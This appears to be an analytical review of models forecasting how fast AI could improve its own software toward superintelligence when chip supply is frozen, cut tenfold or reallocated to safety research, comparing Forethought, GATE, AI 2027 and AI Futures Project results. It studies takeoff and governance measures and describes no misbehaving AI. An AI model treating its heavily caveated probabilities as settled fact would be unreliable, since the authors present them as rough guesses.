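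The first variant accounts for the time training runs take. The initial speed-up already allows for retraining at the start, but if the pace of progress then doubles, training has to take half as long or it will delay further progress. The developer therefore uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it now has to double six times, with the extra doubling used to halve training time.

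The results barely change:

| Progress | Basic model, one year | With retraining, one year | Basic model, four months | With retraining, four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 56% | 57% | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 17% | 19% | 12% | 14% |

(The basic model scores a point lower here than in the main results for one year, presumably because the draws are random.)

One reason is that the pace seldom doubles quickly. In the median run, software would have to double 20 times at the starting rate to double the pace, so giving up one more doubling makes little difference. Forethought's typical figure of five doublings comes from setting r at 2.5, which it describes as close to the median among accelerating runs. In its own range that median is about 1.9, which requires seven doublings. The other reason is that the adjustment works both ways. When progress slows, the developer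 can let training runs get longer again and use the freed gains for capability, which makes the slowdown gentler too. This may be why the chance of ten years goes up slightly.

The variant assumes that training can become as short as necessary. In the simulation with r at 2.4, training would have to become about 35 times shorter than at the start, so a three-month training run would have to finish in under three days. If each round of improvement has a minimum length, as Ord expects, this would mostly affect the extreme simulations. The median simulation speeds up by only a third after its initial jump and would hardly change, but the 18 percent chance of ten years of progress in one year looks too high.

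The second variant simulates the approach to full automation directly. AI that could speed up research 30-fold will not appear suddenly, and if earlier systems had already sped it up tenfold, they would have found many of the easy improvements. Full automation would then begin closer to the ceiling and with a lower r, so ignoring this would overstate the explosion. Forethought's main version accounts for it by subtracting 0.5 from the estimate of r, which the variant does not do. Instead, AI first adds 10 percent to the usual pace of software progress, and its contribution grows steadily for five years until it reaches the sampled speed-up. Compute also grows during those five years and freezes only at the end.

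With the subtraction gone, the middle value of r is 1.7 and the range runs from 0.57 to 5.1. The ceiling moves three OOMs further away, to between 9 and 19, because the clock starts earlier. The results are noticeably more dramatic:

| Progress | Basic model, one year | Gradual start, one year | Basic model, four months | Gradual start, four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 56% | 59% | 41% | 48% |
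| 10 years or more | 17% | 32% | 12% | 24% |

Forethought attributes the difference to the more aggressive inputs, and Davidson has since added that the same simulation with the old inputs gives a slower takeoff than the basic model. The table supports this explanation. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, while the chance of ten years almost doubles. The first depends mainly on the initial speed-up, whose range did not change, and the second depends on r and the ceiling. In the variant, r starts above 1 in 74 percent of draws, up from 58 percent, and the ceiling is at least ten OOMs away in 90 percent, up from 60 percent, though each run covers some of that distance before full automation.

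The paper reports that its conclusion holds in both variants. That is fair for the claim about three years of progress. The claim that ten years of progress in one year is "somewhat unlikely" is less secure, because its probability varies from about one in six to one in three depending on how the modeler handles the years before the freeze.

### Disputes over the inputs

The authors describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They think it understates the extremes in both directions, because it leaves out the possibilities that a radically new kind of AI emerges or that the current approach reaches its limits soon after full automation. It also doesn't specify how AIs would improve software, whether by designing algorithms or by writing better training data.

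Some readers thought the caveats did not go far enough. One objected that the paper's 40 pages of equations and random draws were out of proportion to the evidence, and gave the ceiling as an example. Part of it rests on an estimate that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might be worth a factor of 3 to 30, and the reader asked why not 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. Davidson replied that the model is short and that the paper is long only because it tries to estimate each input from several angles. But he agreed that this part of the estimate was especially ungrounded, that he had probably understated the uncertainty, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. When he raised the upper end of the ceiling by six OOMs, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage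 points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

Another reader argued that a process is only as accurate as its worst input, so an informal guess might be better. Davidson answered that the inputs do not interact in complicated ways, and that writing down the equations lets others put in their own numbers. The median run supports his answer, since its logic is easy to follow by hand. But this simplicity also limits what the simulation can add to its inputs, so someone who rejects the guess about the initial speed-up has little reason to accept the 57 percent.

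A more basic objection is that the simulation treats a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to some larger number of ordinary ones. By the end of the median run's first year, software has doubled 35 times, which is as if the workforce had grown 34 billion-fold. One reader doubted, as Tadepalli does, that quantity can always stand in for quality. Davidson conceded that perhaps no number of average people can equal a genius, but said that the model's two unrealistic assumptions, that ability can be converted into extra workers and that extra workers never stop being useful, should roughly cancel. The model only needs each further step in ability to help about as much as the last.

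Davidson then checked his estimate of how much ability speeds up research. His middle inputs imply that training the automated researchers with ten times the effective compute would make research about four times as fast. A separate calculation, based on a survey of AI researchers about how much faster a laboratory of top experts would be, gave only 2.2 times. He took this as a sign that he may have given ability too much weight, which would make his estimate of r too high. But the lower number also implied that running twice as many copies would be better than training with twice the compute, which he thought was wrong.

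Others asked where the training data would come from. Much recent progress came from training on ever more internet text, and AI researchers can't find another source like it. Davidson called this one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about the intelligence explosion. The AIs would have to produce data themselves, for example by building simulated environments to practice in. He thought they might do this well, because internet text teaches practical skills poorly, but nobody has estimated how much compute it would take. If it takes a lot, a developer with frozen hardware would have to divert that compute from experiments.

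One commenter asked why the model freezes compute, given that it will probably be growing two- to fourfold a year when full automation arrives. Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make research two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. He did not expect the extra compute to make the explosion last much longer, because progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1. A twelve-month run that would cover ten years of progress with frozen compute might cover only about 11 with growing compute.

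## Simulations in which AI takes over research step by step

Forethought's simulation begins with AI that can already do every research job. Other models begin earlier, when AI can do only some of the work, and calculate how its share grows. Most of them also let the supply of chips grow, so their published results combine hardware and software progress. To see the effect of a hardware freeze, a reader usually has to remove the hardware growth themselves. The exception is AI 2027's takeoff forecast, which holds training compute fixed throughout.

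### Davidson's gap without new chips

Open Philanthropy's Full Takeoff Model measures AI capability by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily automate. A task counts if switching to AI would be profitable, organizations could make the change within a year, and there are enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does the task. Takeoff starts at 20 percent, when AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and ends at 100 percent. Davidson calls the starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could bring AI to 5 percent, and by 50 percent the economy might already look very different.

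AI gets from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks through growth in the effective compute of the largest training run. Effective compute is software efficiency times FLOP per dollar times the developer's spending. Measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), the growth rates of these three factors add up, so it is easy to take one out. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a rate for each factor and a median gap of about 3.5 OOMs between 20 and 100 percent, slightly below the 2023 report's best guess of four. The last column below leaves out hardware growth.

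| Growth in OOMs a year | Last decade | Crossing the gap | Crossing the gap, chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Years to cross 3.5 OOMs | 3.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Davidson did not simulate a hardware freeze, so the duration for that case is a first-order estimate. It is probably too short because it keeps a rate of software progress that partly depends on chips that would be missing under a freeze.

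Davidson expected algorithms to improve twice as fast during takeoff as in the previous decade, mainly because AI would be helping with the research. With frozen chips, each level of AI arrives later, and so does its help. That delay is small by itself. If the pace of software progress depends only on how much of the gap AI has crossed, and rises steadily from 0.4 OOMs a year at the start to 1.3 at the end, crossing the gap takes 2.7 years with growing hardware and 4.6 years with frozen hardware.

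The lack of new chips matters more. If training compute grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, the largest training run would use about 22 times as many FLOP after 2.7 years as at the start. Without that growth, a developer has fewer machines for running AI researchers and testing their ideas. If AI didn't speed up research and software improved at the old 0.4 OOMs a year, the crossing would take almost nine years. It could take longer, since the old pace came from a decade in which compute and research staff were both growing.

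However, some of the growth from spending would continue under a freeze. A freeze limits the total number of chips, but the model tracks the largest training run. That run could still grow by using a larger fraction of the world's chips, until the fraction couldn't rise any further. Davidson notes that raising this fraction is one quick way to cross the gap.

In the 2023 report's best-guess scenario, with a gap of four OOMs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives progress and about five years if partial automation also helps with software, hardware and the wider economy. Across the random draws, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and the middle 80 percent run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A hardware freeze would remove the feedback from AI to hardware and weaken the feedback to software.

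For tasks in AI research, the median time from 20 to 100 percent is longer, at 4.3 years. Davidson gave weight to the possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work, so it could already be mostly automated when AI reaches 20 percent of the general economy. A freeze at that point might begin close to where Forethought's simulation starts.

The model's original dates now look too late because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the original settings put AI that can do all cognitive work at about 2040, and settings updated for recent data put it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The simulation keeps running after full automation, but Davidson did not design it to describe that period. He based his guess that superintelligence would follow in under a year on a simpler argument, that AI would multiply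 software research effort more than tenfold while software was already doubling about once a year.

### GATE and the loops that a freeze cuts

Epoch AI's *GATE* puts the same idea inside a full model of the economy. One part turns investment into chips and better algorithms, a second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automation into economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. According to the AI Futures Project, AI can do all cognitive work in 2034 under GATE's median inputs.

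Software in GATE follows the same kind of growth law as in Tadepalli's and Forethought's models. The research input comes from people, AI that does the tasks it has learned, and compute for experiments.

The effects of a hardware freeze on GATE are inferred here from the model's structure, not from a published run. Most of its feedback goes through hardware, since a richer economy buys more chips and pays for research into better ones. With the number and quality of chips fixed, extra money could only go into software research. The planner would also have to divide a fixed stock of chips between training better models and running more copies of existing ones, a tradeoff that growing hardware otherwise eases every year.

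The elasticity of 0.61, which Tadepalli borrowed from GATE, limits what software can do in this situation. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, people move to the other half, and the available chips do as much work as all the people together. Output is then twice what people would produce alone. If software becomes ten times as efficient, output rises to 4.3 times the human-only level, and another tenfold gain brings it to 5.5. All further software gains together add less than a tenth, because output is limited to about six times the human-only level, as it also is in Tadepalli's model.

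This calculation assumes that people whose work AI takes over find other work at once. GATE also has a setting in which they leave the workforce for good. Output is then limited to about 3 times its original level when AI can do half the tasks, 37 times at 90 percent and 1,300 times at 99 percent. In both settings, output can keep growing only if AI learns new tasks, which on frozen chips requires better software.

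GATE also represents algorithmic progress as a single number for all scales, which Epoch AI lists as a limitation. It therefore does not account for the algorithmic gains a developer would miss once its largest run stops growing.

### AI 2027's forecast, with compute fixed

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, listed four milestones rather than simulating tasks or an economy. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best human coder. For each step, they estimated how long people would need without AI help, with a constant research staff and no increase in training compute. Then they estimated how many times faster software research would go with the AI available at each milestone.

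| Step | Time people would need (80 percent range) | Speed-up from AI, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15 percent chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 |

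The middle estimates add up to 118 years of human research. If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each unit of progress, the three steps take about five, four and two months. The published simulation also draws from the wide ranges and has a median of 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. Its 80 percent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that these numbers are mostly intuition. An upper estimate of a million years implies a substantial chance that progress stalls on fixed compute.

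Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, since people would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. A 2,000-fold speed-up on fixed chips would also require AI to learn vastly more from each experiment. Their successor model therefore treats the quality of research decisions separately.

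### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, covers the path from today's systems to superintelligence. AI first takes over coding, until an Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. Next, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher, and human researchers are no longer needed. AI then keeps improving itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In the model, an AI is superintelligent when it is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually every cognitive task.

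At each moment, the model multiplies the number of experiments the company can run by its research taste, meaning how well it chooses and interprets them. The product is an input to the equation for software growth. The number of experiments depends on coding labor and experiment compute, which are imperfect substitutes. Once AI writes all the code, further improvements in coding add little because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Taste has no such limit in the model, since choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips.

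In one run with compute frozen from the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 instead of 2030.

### When taste alone is enough

To find out whether progress would speed itself up, the AI Futures Project considers a case after full automation in which compute is frozen, coding gets no better, and only AI's research taste improves. If each doubling of AI's contribution still takes less time than the last, the group calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether this happens depends on how quickly AI's taste improves as software gets better, relative to how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

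With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of effective compute makes AI's research choices about 19 percent more valuable (an exponent of 0.248) but raises the effort needed for the next equal gain by about 24 percent (an exponent of 0.315), so progress slows. The ratio of the two exponents, 0.79, plays the same role as r and is well below Forethought's middle value of 1.2.

The group reports that each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 percent longer than the one before. Software progress slows more gently, because the speed-up doubles only once for every four doublings of software, so each software doubling takes just 5 percent longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software gains three OOMs in a little over a year, six in two years and eight months, and nine in five years and four months. The one-month start is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores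 the limits of intelligence, but it shows that a run can fail the condition for acceleration and still make large software gains on frozen chips.

The inputs are very uncertain, and taste alone produced acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations. In 17 percent, the acceleration was at least as strong as in AI 2027's forecast, where each doubling of the speed-up took about 70 percent as long as the last. That share rose to 35 percent among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, partly because the group assumed that AIs that learn to code quickly also develop taste quickly. Kokotajlo is not sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster. He suggests that if full automation comes late, far more chips will have accumulated by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

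### What compute growth contributes

In some simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months of full automation. In others, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more compute.

New chips make a large difference to a run that has fizzled, because steady compute growth keeps software growing even when r is below 1. With the median exponents, software eventually grows about 3.7 times as fast as compute, before counting the benefit of extra experiments. Compute growth of half an OOM a year would sustain software growth of nearly two OOMs a year, indefinitely or until software nears its ceiling.

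With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43 percent chance within three years. Both figures include growing compute, so they are upper limits for a freeze that starts at the Automated Coder. The freeze would probably lower the one-year figure less, because compute grows only a few-fold in a year and the fastest simulations usually accelerate through taste alone. Over three years, compute growth has time to sustain progress in runs that would otherwise slow down.

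Lifland's personal estimates are higher, at 30 percent within a year and 60 percent within three. Much of the three-year adjustment reflects the chance that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, none of which the model includes. A hardware freeze rules these effects out, so the 60 percent estimate is a poor guide to that scenario. Lifland also thinks that a company with almost unlimited AI labor would move into research that needs fewer experiments, and this reason for a higher estimate would still apply under a freeze.

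The original version left out the time it takes to train a new model. The revised 2026 version simulates the training run, and the AI Futures Project says this reduces the chance of very fast takeoffs.

### Inputs that move the result most

The speed at which AI's research taste improves has the strongest influence on the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, and it explains most of the difference between the new model and AI 2027's forecast. The group estimated this speed from how quickly AI systems have moved from the level of the median human to that of the best on other measures, but it is a guess that research taste will follow the same pattern.

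The group revised this input in 2026, after early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, suggested that AI was improving faster than expected. On tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts. For each forecaster, the table shows the taste slope, which measures how fast AI moves up the range of human researchers, and the multiplier, which is how much more valuable a top researcher's choices are than a median researcher's. The last column scales the 0.248 from December in proportion to the new inputs. This is a rough calculation, not a published result.

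| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top-to-median multiplier | Implied taste exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 |
| A third member of the group | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 |

If ideas get harder to find at a rate of 0.315 for all three forecasters, software progress on frozen chips would still not accelerate under Lifland's new inputs, but it would under the other two forecasters' inputs. The three would then disagree even though they work on the same model and have seen the same evidence.

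The original model estimated the date of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizons, and the date depends heavily on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's inputs, each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and the Automated Coder arrives in 2029. If the doublings stay equally hard, it arrives five years later.

Thomas Kwa examined this dependence in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). He found that changing this parameter alone, out of the 33 in the AI Futures Model, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine the parameter's value precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined, and argues that directly measuring how much AI speeds up researchers would narrow the range.

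Forecasts made with the original method shifted quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen faster growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

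The AI Futures Project later acknowledged the weaknesses that Kwa described and gave most weight to a new method based on coding speed. In its simplest form, with Kokotajlo's median inputs, AI makes programmers twice as fast today, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Reaching that level takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The trend comes from a period in which compute was growing fast, so it can't simply be extended to a freeze. If hardware supplied half of the trend, as Forethought assumes for recent progress in general, reaching an Automated Coder would take at least three and a half years.

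The group found that estimates based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue all gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and say they may have leaned toward their existing views.

### A simpler model under the same freeze

Kwa's own model has eight parameters. People and compute produce software according to

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

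where L is human labor, C is compute, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labor and compute matter. S and β have the same meaning as in the growth law. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, which is why labor is divided by 1 − f. The automated share depends on effective compute and approaches 100 percent without ever reaching it.

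The model leaves out research taste and assumes that human work is always the bottleneck. In the version METR published, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterward. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035.

Software progress slows sharply if compute is held constant from January 2026. With the middle value of every input, the equation gives about one order of magnitude of progress in the first two and a half years. The second takes until 2036, even though the human staff keeps growing as Kwa assumes. By the start of 2035, software is only about 80 times as efficient as in January 2026. Automation speeds up research, but not nearly enough to offset how quickly ideas get harder to find.

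No combination of inputs within Kwa's ranges would produce an explosion. Even with every input at its most favorable value, the equivalent of r would be about 0.78. Kwa designed the model this way to show that AI research could be almost fully automated by the mid-2030s without an explosion, so the model isn't evidence that an explosion is impossible.

The gap between 80-fold and a thousandfold or more shows how much Kwa's forecast relies on new chips. In the AI Futures Model, software could still improve by several orders of magnitude without them, because better research taste makes every experiment more valuable. Kokotajlo trusts that model's takeoff speeds less than its dates, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about any single input.

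## Simulations in which compute is cut or grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues tie progress to compute even more tightly than Kwa does. They assume compute is the only input to software research and derive that AI's time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute.

### Time horizons that follow compute

The derivation starts from two trends. METR found that AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, the compute OpenAI used for experiments and training also grew at a steady rate, about as fast as its models' time horizon.

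Two equations connect the trends. In the first, the time horizon depends only on the effective compute used for training. The second is the growth law with a different research input:

dS/dt = a × X^λ × S^(1 − β)

X is experiment compute. The equation includes no labor, human or AI, so a million automated researchers would add nothing without more chips. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues adopt it because they find it plausible and because it simplifies the mathematics. They say their model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck.

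If experiment compute grows steadily, software ends up growing λ/β times as fast. Training compute grows too, and if it keeps pace with experiment compute, the result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ (gamma) measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. With γ at 0.45 and λ/β at 0.95, the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

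The value of γ comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. Across about four orders of magnitude, ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of these time horizons from benchmark scores, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also supports only the first equation, because comparing models that share their algorithms can't show whether new algorithms come from experiment compute alone.

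Whitfill and colleagues did not simulate a hardware freeze. If compute stops growing, their formula gives a growth rate of zero, but software would approach that rate only over many years. The second equation gives a better idea of the first few years. Suppose software is improving 3.5-fold a year (their estimate) when the freeze begins, and β is 1. With constant experiment compute, software then gains the same absolute amount every year. After five years it is about seven times as efficient, and the time horizon is about 2.5 times as long, compared with about 380 times as long on the old trend.

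An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. The relationship is linear, so stopping the growth of compute would slow it by about 90 percent in the long run, and the time horizon would double about every six years.

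Replacing these people with AI would not produce an explosion under the same numbers. If AI labor grew in proportion to software, the relevant return would be λ/β times labor's weight in research, or 0.95 × 0.67 = 0.64, which is well below 1. So if these estimates are right, progress would slow on fixed chips even without the assumption that labor doesn't matter.

The strict version already looks doubtful. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If they are right, extra labor is already speeding up research a good deal.

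### The projected delay

Compute is more likely to grow slowly than to stop growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons. Investors would rather raise spending tenfold at a time and check the returns after each increase than pay for a thousandfold increase at once, and larger projects take longer to plan and build.

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending through 2030, reported in the press in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of the forecast's last year. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

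AI then reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, for tasks it completes half the time. For tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than the old trend implies. This delay is longer because AI reaches the 80 percent threshold later, so more of the progress toward it happens during the period of slow growth. For example, if growth dropped to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone that the old trend put in 2029 would arrive two years late, in 2031, and one that it put in 2031 would arrive six years late, in 2037.

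The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues built it into the model, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven. If each gain takes more compute than the last, more of the progress toward that horizon is still to be made when compute growth slows.

These dates are best read as an illustration, as the paper suggests. They rest on one company's spending plans from 2025 and leave out any speed-up from AI labor. The AI Futures Model includes that speed-up and gives different results when compute stops growing. In the run that uses a version of Kokotajlo's inputs, a freeze at the start of 2027 delays the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039. A freeze at the start of 2029 delays it by about a year, to March 2031. Without a freeze, superintelligence follows 1.3 years after the Automated Coder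 in this version. That gap grows to about four years with the 2029 freeze and well over five with the 2027 freeze.

The date matters so much because a company under a freeze keeps the chips it has, and its loss grows only as the chips it would have bought fail to arrive. If full automation is about a year away, the loss has little time to grow.

### A tenfold cut followed by a freeze

A cut takes effect immediately. To estimate how much a cut adds to the effect of a freeze, a modeler can compare two companies with the same starting point. Both stop getting new chips and staff, but one also loses nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, training and running AI researchers.

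Most takeoff models, including the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the standard AI Futures Model, can't represent the second company properly. They multiply all the training compute a company has used by the efficiency of its current software. Suppose a company has used 10^27 FLOP for training and then finds an algorithm that doubles efficiency. In these models, its effective compute immediately rises to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, although it hasn't trained anything with the new algorithm. This shortcut causes little error while compute is growing fast, because most of the training is recent.

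If a model measures capability by multiplying a company's past compute total by its software progress, it has no accurate way to represent a sudden tenfold cut in compute. Shrinking the past total tenfold overstates the slowdown, because it makes the company's best AI an order of magnitude worse overnight. Keeping the total and letting new software multiply it understates the slowdown. Capability then keeps growing at nearly the pace of software progress, even though the company needs compute to benefit from a new algorithm and has only a tenth as much to use.

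A modified version of the AI Futures Model solves this by applying each algorithm only to the compute that the company spends after discovering it:

dE/dt = T × S

E is the effective compute built up so far, which represents capability. T is the FLOP the company uses for training per year, and S is software efficiency. E grows by T × S per year, so the growth rate of capability is T × S/E. The cut reduces T tenfold and doesn't change S or E, so capability doesn't fall but grows at a tenth of its previous rate.

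Capability growth then partly recovers. Software improves more slowly than before because research has also lost compute, but research effort usually falls by less than a factor of ten. Software therefore grows faster than capability for a while, which raises capability's growth rate, T × S/E, until the two grow equally fast.

The long-run slowdown follows from comparing the two companies at the same level of capability. N is how many times slower the company with the cut is at that level, k is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and b is the exponent that describes how fast ideas get harder to find, like β in the growth law.

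1. Capability grows at the rate T × S/E. The company with the cut has the same E, a tenth of the T and a growth rate N times lower, so its software must be 10/N times as good.
2. Software grows at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^b. The company with the cut has k times less effort, and its better software makes further ideas (10/N)^b times harder to find. Its software therefore grows k × (10/N)^b times more slowly.
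3. Capability and software grow at the same rate in the long run, so N = k × (10/N)^b.

Solving for N gives

N = (k × 10^b)^(1/(1 + b))

If b is very large, software hardly improves, both companies make progress only by spending more FLOP, and N approaches 10. If b is close to zero, ideas don't get harder to find, and N is just k, the loss of research effort.

Between these limits, suppose k is 2.5, which is roughly what the AI Futures Model's inputs imply for a tenfold loss of experiment compute, and b is 1. Then N is the square root of 25, or 5. At any given level of capability, the company with the cut has software twice as good as the other company's, which makes its next ideas twice as hard to find. Its progress is therefore slower by a factor of 2.5 times 2, which is also 5. If the modeler had instead kept the past total and let new software multiply it, both companies would have the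 same software at each level of capability, and the slowdown would be about 2.5.

The slowdown is worse at first because the pace takes time to recover. The table continues the example, assuming that capability and software are each growing by one order of magnitude a year when the cut happens and that research effort doesn't grow afterward.

| Gain in effective compute | Freeze only | Tenfold cut, then freeze | Slowdown |
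|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 2.2 years | 6.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 8.2 years | 5.6 |
| 100-fold | 5.7 years | 29 years | 5.2 |

Real takeoffs would be faster in both cases, because AI would be adding to research effort, but the ratio between them should be similar.

In simulations that draw the AI Futures Model's inputs at random, the cut makes progress about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The size of the slowdown doesn't depend much on when the cut happens. With median inputs, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6 across capability levels, and for a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median across the random draws is about 5. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. The other important input, how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, comes from polling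 AI researchers.

The factor of six compares the cut with a freeze, and the slowdown is larger relative to a world in which the chip supply keeps growing. For a freeze at the start of 2029 under Kokotajlo's inputs, the Automated Coder is 2.2 years away. A tenfold cut at the same time would extend that to roughly 11 years.

A real cut would probably have a bigger effect than the simulations show. The modified model treats AI development as one training run that never ends, so a company always builds on what it has. In practice, a new architecture can force a company to start training again from scratch, which takes ten times as long with a tenth of the compute.

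The model also leaves out software gains that appear only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only a company with enough training compute to use it. In that case, a company that lost most of its chips could no longer use its best algorithms in new training runs. Researchers might respond by developing algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today, but nobody knows how much of the loss that would recover.

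A company could also reduce the effect of the cut by protecting whichever of experiments, training and AI labor matters most. The derivation instead assumes that it reduces all three by the same factor.

### Moving compute away from capabilities research

A company can cut its research compute without giving up any chips by shifting some of them to other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from capability research to safety delays every new level of capability, while moving it from customers to safety doesn't change the dates.

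In August 2026, the AI Futures Project modeled a rule that would cut the compute used for capability research, starting at the Automated Coder milestone. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, for an effective total of 10 percent.

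The size of this cut depends on the starting share. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of takeoff under restraint, uses the AI Futures Project's figures for a laboratory at full speed. In those figures, the laboratory puts half of its compute into capability research and takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going from half to an effective 10 percent of compute is a fivefold cut.

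These rules limit a share of compute, though, and the total keeps growing, unlike in the freeze after the tenfold cut. If the total grows by half an OOM a year, a fivefold cut leaves the company with the research compute it would otherwise have had about 17 months earlier, and that lag stays constant. The company also keeps its existing models and software, so as long as compute grows steadily, the rule can't delay it by much more than 17 months. A percentage limit on growing compute therefore causes a roughly fixed delay, while the same cut on frozen chips slows every later step by a similar factor.

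The AI Futures Project's estimate from November fits this reasoning. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company's current allocation, capabilities research takes 64 percent. Reducing that to 15 percent is a 4.3-fold cut, which compute growth of half an OOM a year would make up for in about 15 months. If total compute were also frozen, applying the formula for the tenfold cut to a 4.3-fold cut, with the other inputs unchanged, implies that progress would be about 2.8 times slower while the cap lasted.

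The year's delay is relative to a forecast that changed just before the proposal came out. Eight days earlier, Lifland and colleagues had predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up progress. Under the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. The group has not settled on an explanation for the error, so any delay estimated from the model's account of takeoff is also uncertain.

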